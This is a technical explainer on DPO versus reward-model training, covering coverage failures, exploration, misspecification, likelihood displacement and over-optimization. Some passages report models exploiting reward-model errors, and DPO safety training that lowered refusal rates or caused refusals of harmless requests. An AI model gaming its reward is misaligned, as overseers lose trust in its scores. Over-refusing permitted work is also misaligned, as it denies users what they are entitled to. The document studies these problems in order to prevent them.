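The DPO loss comes from solving the second stage of two-stage training on paper, so both routes should give the same policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a general version of this. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, and training finds the best fit, two-stage and direct training have the same solutions, however few comparisons there are. If training also penalizes leaving the reference policy, the theorem further requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policy. A reward model can't add information about people's preferences either, because it learned about them only from the same comparisons and labels new answers by extrapolating from those.

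So if the two routes give different results, at least one of these assumptions doesn't hold. The comparisons may leave out answers the trained policy will write, a network may be unable to represent the solution, or one route may need more comparisons than the other to find it.

### Answers that nobody compared

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, when the compared answers come from the reference policy, DPO is only guaranteed to work if that policy gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy might write. Two-stage training needs this coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

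Like the loss in Contrastive Preference Learning, DPO's loss can't rule out a policy that favours answers nobody compared, even though DPO uses a reference policy. Suppose there are three equally good answers, and the reference policy writes the third once in a million attempts. A policy that writes each common answer 45% of the time and the rare one 10% of the time fits every comparison between the common answers perfectly. With β = 0.1, its implicit rewards for the common answers are within about 0.01 of the correct value, 0. The loss would be the same if the rare answer were harmful.

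Two-stage training guards against this because it computes the penalty on answers the policy generates. It also helps that developers usually clip or normalise the reward model's scores, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no limit. If every reward model score lies between −1 and 1, no policy can score more than 2 above the reference policy, so the best policy's penalty is at most 2. With β = 0.1, that policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 20.

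This protection can fail when β is small. Suppose the rare answer is missing from the reward model's training data, and the model wrongly scores it 1 while the common answers score 0. The two-stage policy then produces the rare answer about 2% of the time with β = 0.1, but more than 99% of the time with β = 0.05. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage requirement can grow exponentially with the divergence that training allows.

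Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers from the policy. These answers need no labels, and HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network. The table shows how often each model's summaries of Reddit posts won, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
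| Pythia, 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO while staying closer to the reference policy, so some of DPO's drift was not helping. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO with a reward model, which suggests that uncontrolled drift is only part of DPO's disadvantage.

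### Using the implicit Q-function to explore

If people can label answers during training, developers can keep adding to the dataset. In online DPO, the current policy generates pairs of answers, people or another model compare them, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. The new pairs cover the kinds of answers the policy already generates, but they may never include a good answer that it almost never generates.

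Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can be slow even with only two possible answers. They construct a reference policy that rarely produces the better answer. Most pairs then contain the same answer twice, so comparing them teaches nothing. With β = 0.01, online DPO can run for about 134,000 rounds while every policy it produces stays at least 0.125 below the best penalised value. The number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/β.

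Their algorithm, XPO, makes two changes. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Training then minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over the answers ỹ that the reference policy wrote, and α sets how strongly the policy explores. The added term falls when these ordinary answers become less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, the policy has to move some probability to other answers.

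Reading the policy as a Q-function justifies pushing down ordinary answers without knowing whether they are bad. For the best policy, any answer's reward minus its implicit reward equals the value of the prompt, which is 1.240 in the two-token example. If the model lowered AB's implicit reward from −1.240 to −2 while its true reward stayed at 0, the difference would be 2. Making ordinary answers less likely therefore amounts to assuming that the prompt has a higher value and that some better answer exists. If one does, the policy can generate it and people will prefer it. If not, the new comparisons will count against the answers the policy generated, and the DPO loss will correct it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. It is usually intractable with large networks, but here it needs only one extra term.

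Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the best policy XPO has found falls short of the optimum by at most about

(M + R) e²ᴿ √( C log N / T ),

ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. R is the largest possible total reward, M limits the size of the implicit rewards, and N is the number of policies the network can represent. C measures how well the best imaginable dataset could cover all those policies. In the problem with two answers, C is at most 2, because a dataset containing each answer half the time covers everything. The reference policy's own coverage doesn't appear in the bound, and neither does an exponential in 1/β.

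The proof assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that transitions are deterministic. The bound is very loose for real models. If rewards range from 0 to 5, e²ᴿ is about 22,000, and C can be as large as the number of possible answers. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find its minimum.

In a first test, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a separate preference model to supply the labels. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be noise. The theoretical case for exploration is much stronger than this evidence. Exploration also carries a safety risk, because it deliberately makes the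 model try behaviour that its developers haven't seen. This risk is manageable when the model only writes text for a rater to read, but greater when an agent acts on real systems.

### When the policy can't represent the solution

Even unlimited comparisons of every pair won't produce the right policy if the network can't express it. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

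*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, worth 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter u, and its probabilities are proportional to eᵘ for X, e⁻ᵘ for Y and 1 for Z. The reference policy has u = 0, so all three answers are equally likely. Making X more likely than Z necessarily makes Y less likely than Z.

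People who compare X with Z prefer X 73.1% of the time. With β = 1, DPO fits these choices exactly by setting u to 1, which makes Y, the best answer, less likely. Comparisons between X and Y would move u in the opposite direction, so the result depends on how often each pair appears. The table gives the solution for β = 1 and unlimited labels.

| Training | X (worth 2) | Y (worth 3) | Z (worth 1) | Average reward |
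|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs X and Z | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs X and Y | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| DPO, each pair equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Two-stage, unrestricted reward model | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

When X and Z dominate the data, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training, even though every label accurately reflects what people want. The two-stage system avoids this because its reward model learns all three rewards as long as each pair has enough labels, even if some pairs are rare. The second stage then searches for the value of u with the best average result.

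Gopalan and colleagues prove that this is a general property of DPO. Among the implicit rewards that the network can represent, DPO picks the one closest to the true reward, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These proportions don't matter if the network can represent the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which answer the policy favours.

They also conclude that coverage alone isn't enough for DPO, since the reference policy here covers all three answers equally. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that DPO has fitted the rewards accurately. No value of u can fit them accurately in this example.

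### Which network is the weaker one

In the example, the two-stage system has an unrestricted reward model and a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues also consider the opposite case and the cases in between in their study of the performance gap. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
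|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

One example shows both kinds of win. It uses essentially the same one-parameter policy, but X and Y are both worth 1 and Z is worth 0. Suppose people compare each pair equally often. Comparisons of X with Z raise u, and comparisons of Y with Z lower it by the same amount. DPO therefore leaves u at 0, and the policy still produces Z a third of the time, whatever β is.

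A two-stage system with an accurate reward model can learn that moving u far in either direction gets rid of Z. With β = 0.1, it settles on u near 10 or −10, where it writes either X or Y almost every time and Z about 0.005% of the time. Its penalised value is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy doesn't solve the problem for DPO here, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble reinforcement learning.

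If the reward model is restricted instead, so that its score for Z always lies halfway between its scores for X and Y, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The second stage then has no higher-scoring answer to favor, so it returns the reference policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy still almost eliminates Z.

If neither network is adequate but both can represent the same rewards, two-stage training and ordinary DPO again perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both because it fits the rewards most closely for the answers that the current policy generates.

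Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another trained model in place of people's true preferences. Two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. They suggest that DPO beat PPO in some of the original 2023 DPO tests because the reward model used there was weak.

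For language models, a weak policy is probably the more common problem, because advantages are harder to represent than rewards. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

### Extra variables to absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a way to keep direct training without making the result depend on the proportions of the data. For each answer in the dataset, AuxDPO adds an extra number, δ, to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. Developers discard these numbers after training.

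Without a constraint, the extra numbers could fit all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations of δ that would leave the policy unchanged if they were rewards. For the one-parameter policy, X and Y must have the same δ, because an equal bonus for both would not move u from 0. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into two parts.

| | X | Y | Z |
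|---|---|---|---|
| Part the policy can express | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extra number δ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The policy now favours Y, and the proportions of the pairs no longer matter. But the constraint describes the policy's behaviour only near the reference, so the method matches two-stage training only when β is large. With β = 1, it gives Y a probability of 51%, which is better than most of the DPO results in the earlier table but below the 66% from two-stage training.

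On real models, AuxDPO estimates the constraint from the training data and enforces it with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues used AuxDPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general chat preferences, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 39.3% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO scored 46.6%. These tests compared only direct methods, so they don't show how close AuxDPO comes to two-stage training on a language model.

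### A controlled comparison on summaries

Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change several things at once, including the loss, the data and the number of networks. Swamy and colleagues changed only the data. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss and settings throughout. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same human comparisons, and had one extra layer to output a score.

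For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With the same number of updates, this produced better summaries than offline DPO trained on the human comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, which is more surprising because the reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as that model.

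This contradicts what the theorem predicts for networks of equal capacity, so Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations.

Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate. If the extra pairs helped by making optimisation easier, despite containing no new information about people's preferences, more of them should have helped further.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the DPO model on a narrower dataset, in which all the summaries came from the starting model and GPT-4o chose the winners.

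Better control of drift doesn't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same DPO penalty. Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to DPO's problems in general, but don't think it fully explains them.

The models did differ in how well they predicted people's choices on new pairs. The explicit reward model did best, a policy fitted to comparisons without a reference model did worse, and a DPO policy did worst.

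Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the best direction in every square. Large networks tend to find simple functions first when these fit the data, so a reward model can learn the simple rule from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then turns the rule into behaviour, which is harder but takes only computation and no more labels. Direct training has to search through all policies, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

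One result supports this for summaries. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The mathematical example from Shi and colleagues, where only a few features determine the reward, shows the same advantage under stricter assumptions.

Swamy and colleagues fairly describe this as the explanation with the least evidence against it. The experiments cover short summaries by small models. If the explanation is right, a reward model should help little where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. That matters for alignment, because people most need help overseeing work that they can't easily judge. If their judgements of such work are poor, a reward model trained on them would pass the errors on to the policy more efficiently.

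### Choosing a method in practice

In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and used it to score newly generated answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys published training methods and finds that developers increasingly combine them in stages. A system may begin by imitating good answers, continue with preference optimisation, and then use reinforcement learning with a reward model or a checking program. Later stages may also transfer skills from a stronger model. Offline preference training mostly improves behaviour that the model can already produce, while the online stages correct mistakes in the answers it generates.

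The experiments on summaries support this order. Developers with a fixed set of human comparisons can run DPO first, because it takes little compute, and then train a reward model on the same comparisons to label the DPO model's answers. The reward model may not need to be as large as the policy, but it needs fresh human labels as the policy's answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. Otherwise, the policy may start to exploit the reward model's errors.

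If a reward model is too expensive, developers can at least generate answers during training and penalise the model for drifting from the reference model on them, as HyPO does. The generated answers need no labels, and the penalty catches some changes that offline DPO misses.

Choosing the pairs deserves as much care as choosing the loss. Raters can easily compare a decent answer with a terrible one, but a dataset full of such pairs can lead DPO to favour the decent answer over an excellent one. Developers should include comparisons among the best answers they have. If they suspect the reference policy rarely produces the best kind of answer, they need to look for it by exploring or by asking people to write examples.

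DPO alone makes the most sense when the comparisons already contain the kinds of answers the trained model will write, and when any reward model within budget would be much weaker than the policy. Even then, it is a poor choice for agents whose tools or users respond unpredictably.

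## Watching training for falling likelihoods and over-optimization

The DPO loss is a poor guide for deciding when to stop training, because it can keep falling while the model's answers get worse. The table lists quantities to record at regular checkpoints.

| Quantity | Pattern | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers | Keeps growing | The model fits the comparisons, but its new answers may be no better |
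| Log-probability of preferred answers | Falls moderately | Expected, especially after fine-tuning on those answers |
| Log-probability of preferred answers | Falls steeply and doesn't recover | Other answers are gaining a lot of probability, so read some fresh ones |
| KL divergence from the reference, measured on fresh answers | Grows while outside evaluations get worse | Over-optimization; return to an earlier checkpoint |
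| Answer length | Grows while quality at equal length stays flat | The model has learned that longer answers win |
| Entropy of the ten most likely next tokens | Rises, then falls | The model may be settling on tokens that people don't want |

### Why preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. Suppose both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −40, and training moves the preferred answer to −45 and the rejected one to −65. With β = 0.1, the margin grows from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model is now 148 times less likely to write the preferred answer.

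Some decline is normal. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward of answers written by the reference policy is

average of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −β KL(π_ref‖π).

Once the trained model differs from the reference, answers sampled from the reference must lose log-probability on average, because KL(π_ref‖π) is never negative. The training penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers.

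In the two-token example, the reference policy gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. Their implicit rewards under the best policy are 0.760, −1.240, −0.240 and −0.240, which average −0.240. The best policy gives the same answers probabilities of 0.535, 0.072, 0.197 and 0.197, so KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.240. Since β is 1, the average implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref‖π).

The identity applies to all answers sampled from the reference policy, not only the ones people preferred. But developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and then use it as the reference. The preferred answers are then roughly a sample from the reference policy, so their average implicit reward should fall. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. After such fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during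 DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

Preferred answers can become less likely even without that step. Suppose the reference policy in the two-token example writes both answers in every pair, and people choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Under the best policy, the preferred answers have an average implicit reward of −0.030 and the rejected ones −0.451. This decline is harmless because the probability of the best answer, AA, has more than doubled. The average is negative because many preferred answers were mediocre and were chosen over answers that were no better.

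A decline in likelihood is harmful when the probability moves to worse answers. The recorded pairs usually can't show this, because the answers that gain probability may not be in the data.

### When the probability goes to the wrong answers

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the decline in the likelihood of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

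They found both kinds when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the words whose probability rose were other spellings of "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Long answers and conflicting examples can't explain this result, because the training data had neither.

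The cause is the way a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each word has its own list. A word's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden state. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. When the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning.

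This can favour the opposite word. Suppose each list has only one number, which measures how negative the word is: 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the word scores stay fixed, the logit of "Never" falls by 0.75 and that of "No" falls by 0.5, while that of "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

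For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖².

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers. The score was tested by training three models on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the decline.

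Their safety experiment shows why this matters, because training models to refuse unsafe requests made them comply more often. They started with two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers per request, and used DPO to teach them to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training often had to separate two similar answers. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

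Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than training on all the pairs with an added loss term that trains the model to imitate preferred answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell beyond that. Since pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score highest, developers can avoid much of the problem by pairing each refusal with a harmful answer.

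Some later work tries to keep the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering them out. Its method, MixDPO, uses a training curriculum and outperformed two versions of DPO with extra terms that protect preferred answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats ambiguous pairs as evidence about the underlying objective rather than training directly on their margin.

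### A second route to collapse

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another cause besides similarity between answers, a "squeezing effect" in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to whatever was already most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training rejects the third. One gradient step on the logits, with a learning rate of 1, changes the probabilities to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though training didn't reject it. If it belonged to a preferred answer, that answer would become less likely too.

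Developers can watch for this kind of concentration in the model's next-token probabilities. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and tracked the entropy of the ten most likely tokens. During DPO, entropy first rose as the tokens in preferred answers lost their probability advantage over reasonable alternatives. It then fell as probability concentrated on other tokens, often at about the time the model's win rate began to drop. With a different loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability fell and the output became more random.

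One suggestion is to stop training when entropy falls below a threshold. Any threshold needs testing on the task, because a request for a random number should produce higher entropy than a request for a fact. The win rates behind this suggestion also came from a reward model, so the evidence that signals like entropy predict human judgements is indirect.

The best models had intermediate likelihoods for both preferred and rejected answers, so keeping preferred answers as likely as possible isn't the solution either. Models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied answers and had higher win rates. Adding an imitation term can keep likelihoods from falling, but Shi and colleagues found that it can also reduce performance.

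### Over-optimization without a reward model

Over-optimization happens when a model's score on its training objective keeps improving while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in two-stage systems, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then measured how the gold score changed as they optimized against the second model.

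Two years later, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO; identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin; and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

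For all three losses, the win rate rose as models moved away from the reference, then fell. With weak penalties, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and got worse almost immediately. The largest was less affected, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization.

A curve that earlier work had fitted to two-stage training also fits these results:

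win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

The constants a and b have to be fitted to the data. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Plotting win rates against the decline in the likelihood of preferred answers gives a similar hump. Summaries improved when that likelihood fell somewhat but got worse when it fell further.

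Length explains part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length alone predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to the reference, which suggests that a model with little capacity or room to change relies on simple features. But adding a length penalty didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so stable answer lengths don't show that training is going well.

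The usual training statistics were no better as warnings. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

The proposed cause is that the loss doesn't constrain answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small network that chooses among three options at each step. They first trained it to imitate one preferred sequence, then trained it on a single comparison. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the compared sequences became less likely. This toy experiment shows that the missing constraint can lower likelihoods, but not how much of the decline in language models it explains.

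Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises changes only to the probabilities of answers in the data. Each recorded answer contributes π log(π/π_ref) to the penalty, which is smallest when π is about 37% of π_ref. If some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward as every recorded answer, the best solution reduces the probability of every recorded answer, including the preferred ones, to about 37% of its original value or less.

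### What has changed since 2024

Larger and newer models still over-optimize. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. With DPO, win rates rose for a few passes through the data and then fell significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the best model.

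Pipano and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they used β = 0.01 to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's. χPO is a version of DPO with a stronger penalty, and SquaredPO is Pipano and colleagues' own method.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
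| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first training pass kept losing it in each of the next three passes, so a steep early fall is unlikely to correct itself. SquaredPO penalizes an answer more strongly as it becomes less likely, which cut that figure to 4.2%. SquaredPO also avoided the decline in quality, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's. It used standard DPO settings, so tuning might improve its results.

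Barla and colleagues instead train several copies of the model on separate parts of the data. Their method, PEPO, then generates text by favouring answers that are likely under all the copies. On Llama, it beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an imitation term. Generating text takes longer than with DPO, and the result isn't a single model that developers can train further. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reweights the training pairs, and this helped most when the penalty was weak.

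The value of β doesn't reliably show how far a model has moved from the reference model, so developers should measure the distance directly. Rafailov and colleagues found a clear relationship between β and the final KL divergence, but Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that changing β did not predictably limit drift in DPO.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also show why safety tests need to be combined with other evaluations. Across several model families, DPO made models much less likely to answer harmful requests, but it also made them refuse more harmless ones and give worse answers. At β = 0.01, one model's output got so bad that its safety score was meaningless. Their method, Suan, adds a penalty that pulls the likelihoods of both answers in each pair back towards the reference model's. It came close to DPO's safety scores while keeping answers useful.

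### Monitoring without a separate score

With an explicit reward model, developers can score new answers from each checkpoint and compare the scores with human judgements. If the scores rise while people like the answers less, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

The implicit reward can't serve this purpose. Developers can calculate it for fresh answers, but its average over the model's own answers equals the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is 0.222 in the two-token example. This average measures how far the model has moved, regardless of whether its answers have become better or worse.

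Evidence about quality has to come from outside the training objective. People or an independent judge can compare fresh answers from each checkpoint with the starting model's, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data. Comparing answers of similar length helps because GPT-4 and similar judges tend to favour longer ones. Developers can also train a reward model on the same comparisons just for monitoring. Its scores wouldn't come from the policy, but it might misjudge the same kinds of unfamiliar answers.

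## Reading token-level credit out of the trained model

The average implicit reward of a model's own answers does not measure their quality, but the scores of single tokens might be more useful. If low scores reliably marked mistakes, developers could train a model on judgements of whole answers and then use it to find the wrong step in a calculation or the false claim in a summary. They could also see which words training had taught the model to favour.

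### How to compute the scores

Take a finished answer and run it through both the trained model and the reference model. Each model gives every token a probability based on the text before it, and the token's score is

β log( π(token|text so far) / π_ref(token|text so far) ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and a reasoning step has two tokens. Training raised the probability of the first from 0.10 to 0.30, so it scores 0.110. Training lowered the probability of the second from 0.10 to 0.02, so it scores −0.161. The step's score is the sum, −0.051. Adding up the scores of all the tokens in the answer gives its implicit reward.

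These scores are advantages, so they compare a token with the alternatives at that point. A token that already has 99% probability under the reference policy can score at most 0.001 in this example, even if the answer would be wrong without it.

### An altered salary, and a search for likely answers

Rafailov and colleagues provided the first evidence that token scores can locate errors. They used a DPO model to score two summaries of a Reddit post about a job offer, a correct one with an offer of 38k for an entry-level position and an altered one with 250k for a management position. The wrong salary and job level stood out, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed.

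One example proves little, and Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative. They show the scores as shading, without numbers. According to the caption, darker shading means a higher score, so the picture is better evidence that the errors have unusual scores than that they have low scores.

The errors may also stand out because they are surprising. *Se-DPO* measured how much token scores vary between checkpoints and found that they vary most where the reference model is unsure what comes next (rank correlation 0.86). A salary is one such place, since many figures could follow. A better test would include correct but unusual salaries and check whether they stand out too.

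A second experiment used beam search, which keeps the most likely partial answers, without a value network. If DPO had found the optimal policy, β times the log-probability of a partial answer would equal the penalised reward so far plus the value of its last state, minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so searching for likely text would be equivalent to searching for high reward with a perfect value function.

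On 256 test prompts, keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over keeping one, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer, and they won less often even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign of over-optimization. The gain fits the theory, but all the models tested had been trained with DPO, so it's unclear how much the same search would have helped the starting model.

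### Training on the highest-scoring tokens

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses token scores to decide which parts of an answer to learn from. When GPT-4 rated the tokens in a set of preferred answers, about 36% of them accounted for 80% of the total reward. The paper's method, SePO, looks for such tokens without using GPT-4.

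SePO trains a small model with DPO and uses it to score every token in the dataset. It then trains a larger model on only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred answer and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. The larger model's loss compares average log-probabilities and has no reference policy. The closest baseline is SimPO, which uses a similar loss on all the tokens. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard.

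| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8B | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 7B | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 13B | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 15.5% |

SePO beat the better of the two baselines by less than a point each time. On another benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 8.4% to 14.8% as the share of selected tokens grew from 10% to 50%, and then levelled off, so the remaining tokens in this dataset were mostly unnecessary but not harmful.

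Better evidence that the scores contain real information is that weaker scoring models gave worse results. A scoring model with 70 million parameters led to a win rate about 9 points lower than one with 1.4 billion. When the scoring model was trained on less than 40% of the comparisons, the smallest target model ended up worse than before training. Selection also helped with an older, lower-quality dataset, where SePO raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 12.0% to 13.6% and DPO lowered it to 10.6%.

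SePO did less well in mathematics and coding, where it beat the baselines in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the model has to learn.

### Step scores without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one usually requires a label for every step, either from people or from a program that writes several continuations of each step and checks how many succeed. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid step labels by training a language model only on whole solutions marked right or wrong. They fit the log-ratio of the whole solution to these marks, using either DPO on pairs or a cross-entropy loss on single solutions. A step's score is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

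They justify this with a proof that the cumulative score up to any point is a soft value, meaning β times the log of the average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations. In the two-token example, the cumulative score after a first A is 0.194, and applying this formula to the two possible endings gives the same number. But like the Q-function reading of DPO, this holds for any language model, trained or not. The proof guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's scores for complete solutions, but those complete-solution scores can be wrong.

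To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. They scored each solution by its worst step and kept the best one.

| How the scoring model learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training, using its own log-probabilities | 45.8% |
| Step labels from continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 47.8% |
| Whole solutions, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
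| Whole solutions, DPO | 50.4% |

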